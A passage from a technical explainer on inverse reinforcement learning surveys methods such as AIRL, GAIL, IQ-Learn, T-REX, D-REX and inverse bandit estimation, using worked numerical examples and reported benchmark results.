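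If $g$ may also depend on the action, $h=0$ and $g=\log\pi$ fit just as well, so the split between $g$ and $h$ is meaningless. The condition about shared predecessors can fail in an ordinary-looking environment. For example, a cat might have to change floors at every step, with two places to choose from on each floor. No upstairs place then shares a predecessor with a downstairs one. Adding 1 to both upstairs rewards and subtracting 0.9 from both downstairs rewards changes none of the cat's choices, so we can't tell from $g$ which floor it prefers.

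Random outcomes cause a different problem. The probability of taking the motorway doesn't depend on whether a jam follows, but $h(s')$ does. With the correct soft values, 0 at work and −4.31 in the jam, $f$ differs by 3.9 between the two outcomes, so it can't equal the log probability in both. Kang describes a fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), who replaced $h(s')$ with its average under a learned transition model. A correct fit is then possible, but it isn't unique unless constant potentials are the only ones whose expected next value is the same for every action.

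Researchers often use AIRL on tasks that break at least one of these conditions. It may still produce a useful reward, but the theorem no longer applies. AIRL also has to run its policy in the environment or a simulator, and the alternating updates can fail to converge.

### Matching behaviour without a reward

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (2016), or GAIL, has a similar loop but puts no structure on the classifier. The classifier's log odds for a choice are the log of the ratio between how often the demonstrator makes it and how often the policy does. Suppose the cat makes a single choice between the windowsill and the rug, and picks the windowsill 71% of the time, while the policy picks it 60% of the time. The classifier gives the windowsill a score of $\log(0.71/0.60)\approx0.17$ and the rug a score of $\log(0.29/0.40)\approx-0.32$, which moves the policy towards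 the windowsill. Once the policy picks the windowsill 71% of the time, both scores are zero.

The classifier contains the least information exactly when GAIL has succeeded, so anyone who saved it and trained a new agent on it would be using the zero reward. AIRL avoids this because its formula for $D$ includes the policy's own probabilities, so $f$ must match them when $D$ is one half. GAIL remains a good method for copying behaviour, which is what Ho and Ermon designed it for.

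IQ-Learn, by Garg and colleagues (2021), dispenses with the classifier. It trains one network for the action value $Q$, and reads the reward off it by subtracting the expected value of what comes next:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_Q(s')$$

Here $V_Q$ is the smoothed maximum of $Q$ from the maximum causal entropy rule. Any $Q$ gives a reward this way, and $Q$ is the correct soft action value for that reward. Kang shows that the training objective amounts to the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions minus a penalty on large rewards. The likelihood doesn't change if all the action values in a state rise by the same amount, so only the penalty determines which reward is learned among those that differ by potential shaping.

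In the cat's single choice, the likelihood fixes the difference between the two rewards at 0.9. A weak penalty on the squared reward, averaged over what the cat did, then sets the rewards to 0.26 for the windowsill and −0.64 for the rug. The zero point depends on how often the cat chose each place, not on what it wants. With many states, each state's rewards get their own shift, so they may no longer predict behaviour if the transitions change.

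### Fixing the shaping with a known reward

Knowing the reward of one action in each state, which Kang calls the anchor action, removes the ambiguity that the penalty resolves by convention. At the junction, suppose the observer knows that the back road has a reward of $-3$ and the slip road a reward of $-5$, and sees a driver who follows a maximum causal entropy policy with $\beta=1$.

1. In the jam, the driver takes the slip road half the time. The soft value of a state is the value of any action minus the log of its probability, so the jam is worth $-5-\ln 0.5\approx-4.31$.
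2. At the junction, the driver takes the back road 23% of the time, with a log probability of −1.48. The junction is therefore worth $-3+1.48=-1.52$.
3. The motorway's log probability is −0.26, so its action value is $-1.52-0.26=-1.78$.
4. Of this, $0.9\times0.2\times(-4.31)\approx-0.78$ is the expected cost of jams. The remaining −1 is the motorway's own reward, which is correct.

The calculation works with random outcomes and with rewards that depend on the action, neither of which AIRL's guarantee covers. But the calculation depends entirely on the known rewards being right. An observer who mistakenly believed that the back road had a reward of −2 would conclude that the motorway had a reward of 0, and the driver's choices at this junction would not reveal the error.

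GLADIUS, the 2025 method with a second network for the average next value, builds the anchor into the training of a neural network for $Q$. Kang, one of its inventors, argues that AIRL and GAIL need fresh samples from the policy, that IQ-Learn relies on a penalty to determine the shaping, and that a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues has to estimate the transitions and solve the forward problem repeatedly. GLADIUS avoids these drawbacks under its own assumptions, which include an anchor in every state and a network able to represent the true $Q$. Economics problems often have a natural anchor, such as the price of a new engine in Rust's study of bus maintenance, but it is harder to name one for a cat or a robot's teacher.

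### Many peaks in the space of rewards

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global one, so the observer can use gradient ascent from any starting point. Non-linear rewards lack this guarantee. Suppose a cat gets a reward of 1 within two degrees of its favourite temperature and 0 elsewhere, and all the spots in the house are between 10 °C and 30 °C. If the observer first guesses that the favourite is 35 °C, a small change to the guess changes no prediction, so the gradient is zero. Levine and colleagues also encountered local maxima, which they handled by restarting from several random points.

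Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, searched the whole space of reward parameters instead of climbing from one point. Bayesian optimisation suits functions that are expensive to evaluate, as the likelihood is when each evaluation means solving the forward problem. The search goes as follows:

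1. Compute the negative log-likelihood for a few settings of the reward parameters.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. It takes reward parameters as input and predicts the negative log-likelihood, with a standard deviation, for settings not yet tried.
3. Pick the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far.
4. Solve the forward problem for that setting, add the result and return to step 2.

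For a given predicted score, a setting's expected improvement rises with the uncertainty of the prediction. A setting predicted to match the best score so far, with a standard deviation of 1, has an expected improvement of 0.40. A setting predicted to score 1 worse than the best, with a standard deviation of 3, has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the search tries it first.

The usual kernel failed here. It assumes that nearby parameters give similar likelihoods and that distant ones are unrelated, but adding 100 to every reward moves the parameters a long way and changes no choice. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare rewards by how highly they rank the demonstrations. For a demonstrated trajectory $\tau$ and a set $F$ of random trajectories with the same start and length, they compute

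$$\rho_\tau(\theta)=\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\exp R_\theta(\tau)+\sum_{\tau'\in F}\exp R_\theta(\tau')}$$

If the demonstration earns 3 and two random trajectories earn 1 and 0, $\rho$ is 0.84. Adding the same amount to all three returns leaves $\rho$ unchanged. Potential shaping also cancels if the trajectories are long enough. Calculating $\rho$ does not involve $Z$. The kernel then compares reward functions by the distance between their values of $\rho$, one for each demonstration, rather than between their parameters.

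They counted the iterations each method needed to find a reward whose policy earned as much as the expert. One test was a small grid with coins and the other a Swedish road network, Börlange, with artificial trips:

| Method | Coins: success | Coins: iterations | Roads: success | Roads: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation with $\rho$ | 70% | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| Bayesian optimisation, usual kernel | 50% | 30 | 80% | 9.5 |
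| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 80% | 631 | 80% | 98 |
| AIRL | 70% | 70 | 100% | 80 |
| Guided cost learning | 40% | 278 | 80% | 375 |

Each iteration of AIRL and guided cost learning takes less computing time because these methods don't solve the forward problem exactly. Wulfmeier and colleagues' method isn't in the table because it gave no meaningful results in any of the environments, which suggests that gradient training of a network can be fragile outside the benchmarks it was built on.

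The search also found several separate regions of good rewards, where the Bayesian method had found only the one around the truth. On the road network, any reward with the right trade-off between travel time and left turns explained the trips. Some rewards had a higher likelihood than the true one, which is normal with a limited sample but can do harm. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, the reward's parameters included the distance that counted as arriving. After 11 iterations, the best reward had a small threshold and trained the arm to approach the target. After 90, the search had found a large threshold that fitted the demonstrations better, but the resulting policies succeeded less often. The demonstrations all went to the target, so they contained no evidence that stopping short was a failure.

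Averaging the parameters is also a mistake when there are several peaks. If the evidence allows a favourite temperature of 15 °C or 25 °C, the average is 20 °C, which the cat may dislike. Averaging the reward functions is safe because it gives a reward with a bump at each temperature. This average is the posterior mean reward, which is best for training an agent.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a newer kind of assessor in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their model estimates from camera images how much of a task a robot has finished, rather than explaining a demonstrator's choices. It learns this from recordings in which people have marked the stages and the mistakes, and engineers can then use the change in progress as a reward. If an image fits both a stage at 30% and one at 80%, the average of 55% corresponds to neither, so the model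 predicts a distribution over progress and outputs the peak nearest to its previous estimate. On 3,156 recordings of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, it was more accurate and more consistent over time than the previous best method. The labels remove much of the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, but they require people to decide what counts as progress.

Bayesian optimisation doesn't extend easily to large assessors. Balakrishnan and colleagues searched over only a few parameters and left higher dimensions to future work.

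### Hundreds of millions of parameters

The Google Maps system used gradient methods to fit 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, according to Rawat and Rust, who know of no larger published application. By comparison, the 2008 model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers described each path with 22 features.

Most of the engineering work is on the forward problem. Google's researchers split the road network by region across machines and compressed the graph to save memory and computation. They also started each backward sweep from values closer to the solution.

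The model has 360 million parameters for some 200 million road segments, or nearly two per segment. That is enough to give individual roads their own corrections, which can capture things no feature records, such as a gate that looks closed on the map but is always open. These corrections improve predictions on roads with many trips, but they don't help with a new road, whose reward would have to be inferred from the features it shares with existing roads.

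## Locating the peak of a reward from actions near it

A driver at a junction chooses from a few turns, but a driver slowing down for a bend chooses from a continuous range of speeds, where neighbouring speeds have almost the same reward. An observer can then work out the best speed from a cluster of speeds around it, even if the driver never hits it exactly. Except for those from one user study, the numbers in the next three subsections are made up for illustration.

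### One peak

Let $x$ be a single continuous action. Under softmax choice, the density of the agent's actions is

$$p(x)\propto\exp(\beta\,r(x))$$

At the peak $x^*$ the reward has no slope, so close to it a smooth reward looks like a parabola:

$$r(x)\approx r(x^*)-\tfrac{k}{2}(x-x^*)^2$$

The curvature $k$ determines how fast the reward falls on either side. Putting the second formula into the first gives

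$$p(x)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\beta k}{2}(x-x^*)^2\Big)$$

which is a normal distribution centred on the peak, with variance $1/(\beta k)$. If $\beta=4$ and $k=1$, the actions have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.05, so the observer can locate the peak about ten times more precisely than the agent hits it.

As with the three discrete actions earlier, we can't determine the level of the reward, or its scale separately from $\beta$. The height of the peak, $r(x^*)$, cancels out of the formula, and a variance of 0.25 is equally consistent with $\beta=4$ and $k=1$ or with $\beta=1$ and $k=4$.

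The observer also learns very little about the reward away from the peak. In the example, the reward is 2 lower at a distance of 2, where the density is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, of its maximum. Only about one action in 16,000 lands at least that far away, so 100 samples almost certainly contain none. The samples would look the same whether the reward leveled off beyond that distance or dropped to −1,000.

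### Two peaks

A second peak of similar height would attract actions of its own. The share of actions around a peak depends on both its height and its width. Suppose one peak is 0.5 higher than another, far away, but has a curvature of 100 instead of 1. With $\beta=4$, the ratio of actions near the high, narrow peak to actions near the low, broad one is

$$e^{4\times0.5}\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx\frac{7.39}{10}\approx0.74$$

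Out of 100 actions, about 43 fall near the high peak and 57 near the low one, so the region the agent visits most does not necessarily contain its best action.

The density at the top of each peak still ranks them correctly. It is 7.39 times greater at the high peak, because the 43 actions there have a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.5 for the other 57. An observer who knows $\beta$ can also recover the difference in height, $\ln(7.39)/4=0.5$, with a standard error of about 0.06. But this works only if the observer measures density on a fine enough scale. With bins of width 2 centred on the peaks, the observer would count 55 actions at the low peak and 43 at the high one.

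More dimensions make the problem worse. If the high peak is ten times narrower than the broad one in each of two dimensions, it receives only 7% as many actions. With seven dimensions, as for a robot arm with seven joints, it receives fewer than one action in a million.

People may not follow softmax choice closely enough for these ratios to hold. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed online participants a grid with an obstacle and two equally short routes around it, and 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two extra routes on the right, much like the one already there. Softmax choice predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, but 41% of the 37 participants still went left. Bobu and colleagues therefore proposed a choice rule that gives an option less weight the more similar alternatives it has.

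An observer who wrongly assumes softmax choice can misjudge how much the heights of the two peaks differ. Suppose a person first chooses between the regions by the height of their peaks alone, and then picks a point within the chosen region. About 88% of the actions would fall near the higher peak, and the observer would infer that it is higher by 1.08, more than twice the true difference.

### Flat tops, limits and perfect aim

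Some rewards have no single best point. Suppose every action between −1 and 1 is equally good and the reward drops steeply outside that range. The actions spread evenly over the range, and their average falls near the middle. Their variance is 1/3, so an observer who fits a parabola gets a curvature of 0.75 and wrongly concludes that the edges are 0.375 worse than the middle. A plot of the samples would show the mistake, because they would be spread evenly instead of forming a bell curve.

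A limit on the action causes a different error. Suppose an engine cannot go above full throttle and the reward is still rising there with a slope of 1. With $\beta=4$, the actions lie 0.25 below the limit on average. Averaging 100 actions therefore places the peak about 0.25 below the best available action, an error ten times the standard error of 0.025. The highest of the 100 actions is a much better estimate because it typically lies within 0.003 of the limit. Bobu and colleagues point out that movements near a joint limit also have few similar alternatives, so their rule and softmax choice differ there too.

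A perfectly optimal agent reveals the location of a peak in one action, but its actions have no spread, so they are consistent with any curvature. If the reward has a flat top, the agent may always choose the same point on it out of habit, and the observer will mistake that point for a peak. If the reward has two peaks, the agent never visits the lower one.

### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

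An agent can also stay at a lower peak because it has never looked further. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) gives the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Most methods would look for a reward that makes the whole route good. Levine and Koltun assume only that small changes to the demonstration would make it worse.

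Let $u$ be the list of all $d$ numbers that make up the actions in a demonstration, and $r(u)$ the total reward, with $\beta$ absorbed into it. The observer doesn't know where the peak is, so the method fits a parabola around the demonstration instead. It uses the slope $g$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H$ at that point. The normalising constant then has an exact formula, and the log-likelihood is approximately

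$$\log P(u)\approx\tfrac12\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log\det(-H)-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

For a single action at distance $\delta$ from a peak with curvature $k$, this becomes

$$-\tfrac12 k\delta^2+\tfrac12\log k-\tfrac12\log2\pi$$

which is the log density of the normal distribution from the one-peak example. The first term penalises rewards that put the peak far from the demonstration, and the second favours sharp peaks. If the demonstration is 0.5 from the peak, the most likely curvature is 4. A flatter reward would spread the probability too widely, and a sharper one would make a miss of 0.5 too unlikely. A constant reward has no curvature and a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so the method rules out the zero reward that fits every demonstration under optimal choice.

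The algorithm adjusts the reward's parameters to increase this likelihood, without solving the forward problem. If it treats the environment's response to small changes as linear, computing time grows in proportion to the demonstration's length rather than to its cube.

The logarithm in the formula may be undefined when the current reward puts the demonstration in a valley. To prevent this, Levine and Koltun start with an artificial feature that adds curvature everywhere, and double its weight until every demonstration is on a peak. They then reduce the weight to zero gradually, because reducing it too fast can leave $H$ nearly impossible to invert.

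The method uses only the slope and curvature at each demonstration, so it ignores how often the agent visits each peak. In the two-peak example, it could not use a 43 to 57 split in visits to infer which peak is higher. It can compare peaks only through features they share. But Levine and Koltun acknowledge that when demonstrations are the best possible, methods that assume so can learn more from each one.

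They tested the method on a simulated plane whose reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. To create locally optimal demonstrations, they started from random actions and improved them until no small change helped. They then used each learned reward to plan the best possible paths from 32 new starting points, and measured how much true reward those paths lost. Their method converged to the correct policy, but the maximum entropy method didn't, no matter how many locally optimal demonstrations it received.

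On a simulated robot arm, the maximum entropy method divided the states into a grid and became impractical with more than two links. The new method handled longer arms with little loss of quality. Only a version with a Gaussian process reward could learn from the position of the arm's tip alone.

Finally, people drove a simulated car in three styles, with 16 demonstrations of 13 seconds each. The learned rewards reproduced the demonstrators' habits on new examples with varying accuracy:

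| Style | Average speed: learned / human (km/h) | Time close behind others: learned / human (s) | Time close in front: learned / human (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgater | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

The learned tailgater drives 15% slower than the human one and never gets in front of anyone. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so this test can only show that the behaviour is similar.

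The method needs a deterministic environment and features without sudden jumps. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) also avoids exploring a continuous space at random. It repeatedly computes the best trajectory under the current cost estimate and compares it with the demonstration. These trajectories are more informative than random ones, so estimating the normalising constant takes fewer of them.

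### Learning from ranked demonstrations

All of this assumes that the actions surround a peak or at least lie near one. If a beginner always enters the bend too slowly, the average speed is too low, and more samples only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. But if the observer also knows which attempts were better, they can use that ranking to tell in which direction the reward rises.

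T-REX, from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trains a neural network to give higher total reward to higher-ranked trajectories. Let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the total reward that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to trajectory $\tau$. If trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$, the loss for that pair is

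$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,R_\theta(\tau_i)-R_\theta(\tau_j)}\big)$$

Training minimises the sum of these losses over the ranked pairs. Each loss is minus the log of the probability that a judge following softmax choice with $\beta=1$ picks the better trajectory. If the network gives the better trajectory a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, the loss is 0.13. If it gives them the opposite totals, the loss is 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so any reward that gives the better trajectory in every pair a higher total has a lower loss.

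For the Atari video games, the demonstrations were 12 full games by a program at different stages of its training, which gives 66 possible pairs. T-REX works in two steps:

1. Cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the ranked games. The clip from the better game must start no earlier than the clip from the worse one, which encourages the network to give more reward for progress. Train the network on the clips, with the score and remaining lives hidden.
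2. Train a new player on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

The method never sees the demonstrator's actions. Since the clips already have labels, it doesn't solve the forward problem while learning the reward.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for someone to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy act at random 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. It assumes that more random actions give worse results, so it ranks trajectories with fewer random actions higher and passes the ranked trajectories to T-REX. In tests, performance fell almost steadily as the share of random actions increased.

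The following scores are averages under the true reward:

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
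| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Each method beat its best demonstration in all but one or two of the games, often by a wide margin. The table somewhat overstates the methods' performance because it shows the best of three training runs, which an observer couldn't identify without the true reward.

T-REX still worked with some errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they put between 59% and 88% of the pairs in the right order, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Their ranking was least accurate for Enduro, where the score fell from 587 to almost zero. Ranking simulated robots' attempts in the order the learner made them also worked in most cases.

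### When extrapolation works

A ranking shows that reward rises from one demonstration to the next, but not where it stops rising. Suppose a beginner enters a bend at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and a teacher ranks the faster attempts higher. A reward equal to the speed fits this ranking, and so does a reward that peaks at 3.5. An agent trained on the first reward would go as fast as the car allows. Any method that goes beyond the best demonstration has to assume how the reward behaves there, and in T-REX that assumption is whatever pattern the network learns most easily.

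Brown and colleagues' paper on D-REX gives a condition under which the learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the condition is

$$J^*-J^D>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the largest possible total reward and $J^D$ is the demonstrator's. $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature total between the truly best policy and the learned one, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, an $\epsilon_{\max}$ of 0.01 requires the demonstrator to fall short of the best policy by more than 2, and an $\epsilon_{\max}$ of 0.1 raises this to 20. So a poor demonstrator is easier to beat. But $\epsilon_{\max}$ is taken over all states, including those that no demonstration reached, where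 the observer knows least about the reward.

The D-REX paper proves that seven comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of the possible reward weights, if each comparison cuts the remaining possibilities at random. Real comparisons are not random in this way. D-REX's comparisons come from a single copied policy with different amounts of noise, so many of them probably rule out the same rewards.

Brown and colleagues tested whether T-REX extrapolates by comparing the learned reward with the true one on play much better than any demonstration. The two rewards agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and poorly in the other three games. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long matches without a clear winner. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. With human demonstrations, it also scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, another maze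 game.

On Q\*bert, the learned reward extrapolated badly, yet the player scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, which no demonstration contained. D-REX's player also exploited a known loophole in the game. A player can therefore score highly without correctly inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do. Agreement between the learned reward and the true reward isn't a reliable test either. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports high agreement but poor behaviour on one simulated robot, and lower agreement but good behaviour on another.

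Ranked data that lie on one side of a reward's peak don't show that there is a peak. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give a clear example in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used over 52,000 comparisons to learn a reward for a simulated robot that feeds a person. The learned reward ranked pairs of new trajectories correctly 97.6% of the time, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% when trained on the true reward. In nearly all the comparisons, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network had learned to reward moving the spoon towards the back of the head rather than being close to the mouth, so it also rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

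### Later work

Comparisons have since been used to train assessors for many robots at once. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings, including many failures, from 21 kinds of robot. The training program ranks a successful recording above a failed one, and a recording played forwards above one that partly runs backwards, so people don't have to compare the recordings.

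One test measured how well the model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts on robots and scenes outside the training data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed recordings as well raised it to 0.64. On a real robot, training with the model's rewards increased the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. However, the model treats the end of an expert's recording as 100% progress, so it learns the location of the peak from this label, and nothing in this training would move the peak beyond that point.

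*SPLASH!* (2025), which builds on D-REX, attributes the weakness of ranking methods on long tasks partly to the difficulty of comparing different stages of a task. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), T-REX did exceptionally well on a simulated running robot as the demonstrations got worse, but a newer method usually did better on other tasks.

Combining rankings with an ordinary model of the demonstrator can also produce a reward with a valley between the agent and the peak, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). Suppose an agent currently does A, and the observer has a poor demonstration B and a good one C. The learned reward can fit the ranking by making C high and B low, even lower than A. If the agent has to pass through something like B to reach C, its reward falls when it tries, and it goes back to A.

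Sometimes the demonstrator never performs the task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. The network then inferred rewards from demonstrations that only gestured towards a goal, without picking up or placing anything. A simulated robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 when trained on the true reward. Imitation methods scored zero or less. The extra information comes from the paired examples, so somebody must already know the rewards for those.

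Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, don't use rankings or known skill levels. They treat each demonstrator's record as a mixture of optimal and poor choices, in unknown proportions. If 10% of one person's choices are optimal and 5% of another's, an optimal choice appears twice as often in the first record. Their program estimates the proportions and the quality of each choice together. Swapping the labels "optimal" and "poor" would fit the records equally well, so an expert has to judge at least one choice. In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal choices, even when these made up 5% to 15% of each record. It doesn't have to extrapolate, because it assumes that the data already contain the best actions.

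Some programs outperform their demonstrators mainly for reasons other than inferring the reward. The method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with a bonus for exploration. In Beam Rider it scored 11,453 on average, compared with 1,918 for the expert. When random actions replaced half of those in the demonstrations, it still scored 10,735. Because the score depended so little on the quality of the demonstrations, the method's advantage over the expert probably came more from exploration than from anything it inferred about the expert's reward.

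## What exploration reveals before the agent settles

A settled agent's small errors show the shape of its reward near the peak, but hardly anything about options it has stopped choosing. An agent that is still learning how much reward each option gives also tries the bad ones, and how long it keeps trying a bad option depends on how bad it is. Russell asked in a 1998 abstract whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

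A gambler has two slot machines. Each play pays 0 or 1, and the machines pay 0.75 and 0.25 on average. This is a bandit, a decision problem with one state and several options, or arms, each with an unknown average reward. An arm's gap is how much less it pays on average than the best arm, so the worse machine has a gap of 0.5. Regret is the average reward the gambler loses compared with always playing the best arm, which here is 0.5 for each play of the worse machine.

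A gambler who already knows which of two machines is better plays it every time. After 10,000 plays, an observer knows which machine is better, but the record would look the same if the gap between their average payouts were 0.01. A gambler who doesn't know which is better has to try both. The error in an average over $n$ plays shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so if the gap is half as large, the gambler needs about four times as many plays to notice it.

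### How learners divide their plays

Upper confidence bound, or UCB, is a standard algorithm for bandits. It takes each arm's average payout so far, adds a confidence width that shrinks as the arm gets more plays, and picks the arm with the highest total. In a run of $T$ rounds, a common width for an arm with $n$ plays is

$$C(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

An arm can therefore win because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it.

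Successive elimination uses the same width but plays all the remaining arms in turn. It drops an arm for good once the arm's average is at least $2C(n)$ below the best average.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average payout. In each round it draws one value from every distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the payouts so far.

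Explore-then-commit is cruder. It plays arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then stays with whichever arm has the better average.

The table shows roughly how often the worse of two arms gets played in 10,000 rounds, if the averages the learner sees are close to the true ones and explore-then-commit explores for 464 rounds (10,000 to the power of two thirds):

| Demonstrator | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.25 |
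|---|---|---|
| Already knows the better arm | 0 | 0 |
| Explore-then-commit | 232 | 232 |
| UCB | 62 | 214 |
| Successive elimination | 295 | 1,179 |

### The inverse bandit problem

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) studied how to estimate the reward gaps between arms from a single record of a learner's choices, without seeing any rewards. They call this the inverse bandit problem. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the learner's choices, just as it doesn't change a settled agent's, so the observer can recover only the gaps unless it already knows the best arm's reward.

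They first proved a limit that applies to every learner and every method of estimation. Take any bandit whose payouts are 0 or 1 and whose averages all lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and let $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ be the expected number of plays of a worse arm $i$. There is always a second bandit such that, on at least one of the two, the expected error in the estimated average of arm $i$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}}\right)$$

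With 295 expected plays, the limit is 0.0036, because even an observer who saw every payout would have only 295 of them to average, and plays of one arm give no information about another arm.

This limit falls very slowly when the learner is good. The number of times UCB and successive elimination play a bad arm grows with $\log T$, so extending the run from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles the plays of that arm, from 295 to 589, and lowers the limit by 29%.

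Exploration reveals the size of the gap between two arms' rewards only if the gap influences when the learner stops trying an arm. In explore-then-commit, it doesn't. The algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so it counts as a successful learner, but it plays the worse arm 232 times whatever the gap. An observer can therefore learn which arm it settled on, but not how much better that arm seemed.

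The obvious approach for the other learners is to count plays. Since the count is roughly proportional to $\log T/\text{gap}^2$, the observer could estimate

$$\widehat{\text{gap}}=C_0\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}}$$

for some constant $C_0$. This usually ranks the arms correctly, but Guo and colleagues show that its error does not shrink as the record grows. The difficulty is the constant. With $C_0=1$, the 295 plays under successive elimination give a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.5, and the 62 plays under UCB give 0.39. A longer run raises the count and $\log T$ together, so the estimate stays wrong by about the same factor.

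### Reading the gap from the moment of the drop

An observer who knows the algorithm can do better. For successive elimination the argument takes three steps:

1. Just before the learner drops an arm, the arm is still in play, so its average must be less than $2C(n-1)$ below the best average.
2. At the drop, the difference is at least $2C(n)$. One extra play hardly changes the width or the averages, so the difference between the averages is very close to $2C(n)$.
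3. After that many plays, the averages the learner has seen are close to the true ones.

The gap is therefore about twice the confidence width at the drop:

$$\widehat{\text{gap}}=2C(n)=2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

If the run has 10,000 rounds and the learner drops a machine after 295 plays, this is $2\sqrt{18.42/295}\approx0.50$. Nearly all the error comes from luck in the payouts, because the width $2C$ barely changes from one play to the next (it was 0.501 one play earlier). For machines that pay 0.75 and 0.25 on average, the difference between their averages over 295 plays each has a standard error of about 0.04.

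If the gap is too small, the learner never drops the arm. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, each gets at most 5,000 plays, and the observer can conclude only that the gap is probably below about 0.12.

UCB never drops an arm but keeps switching between them. It always plays the arm with the higher total of average plus width, so the order of the totals reverses at each switch. Around the last switch, the two totals are nearly equal, so the gap between the averages is roughly the difference between the widths. With 62 plays of the worse arm and about 9,900 of the better one, that is $0.545-0.043\approx0.50$. An observer who mistook this learner for successive elimination would double the first width and report a gap of 1.09, which is impossible for arms that pay between 0 and 1.

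For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues proved that the error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(\mathbb{E}[n_i]\sqrt K\big)}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}}$$

with $K$ arms. Apart from the logarithm, this matches their lower limit, so the choices are nearly as informative as the payouts would have been. An observer who knows the algorithm but not the constant in its widths can still recover the gaps up to a common factor, which is enough to say that one arm falls twice as far short as another.

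### Learners that explore more

An observer can infer the rewards more accurately when the learner plays the worse machine more often. To vary the amount of exploration, Guo and colleagues replaced $\log T$ in the width with $(T^\alpha-1)/\alpha$, which approaches $\log T$ as $\alpha$ approaches zero. With $\alpha=0.25$ and 10,000 rounds, this term is 36 instead of 9.2. Successive elimination then drops the worse machine after 1,152 plays instead of 295, which roughly halves the observer's error but quadruples the learner's regret.

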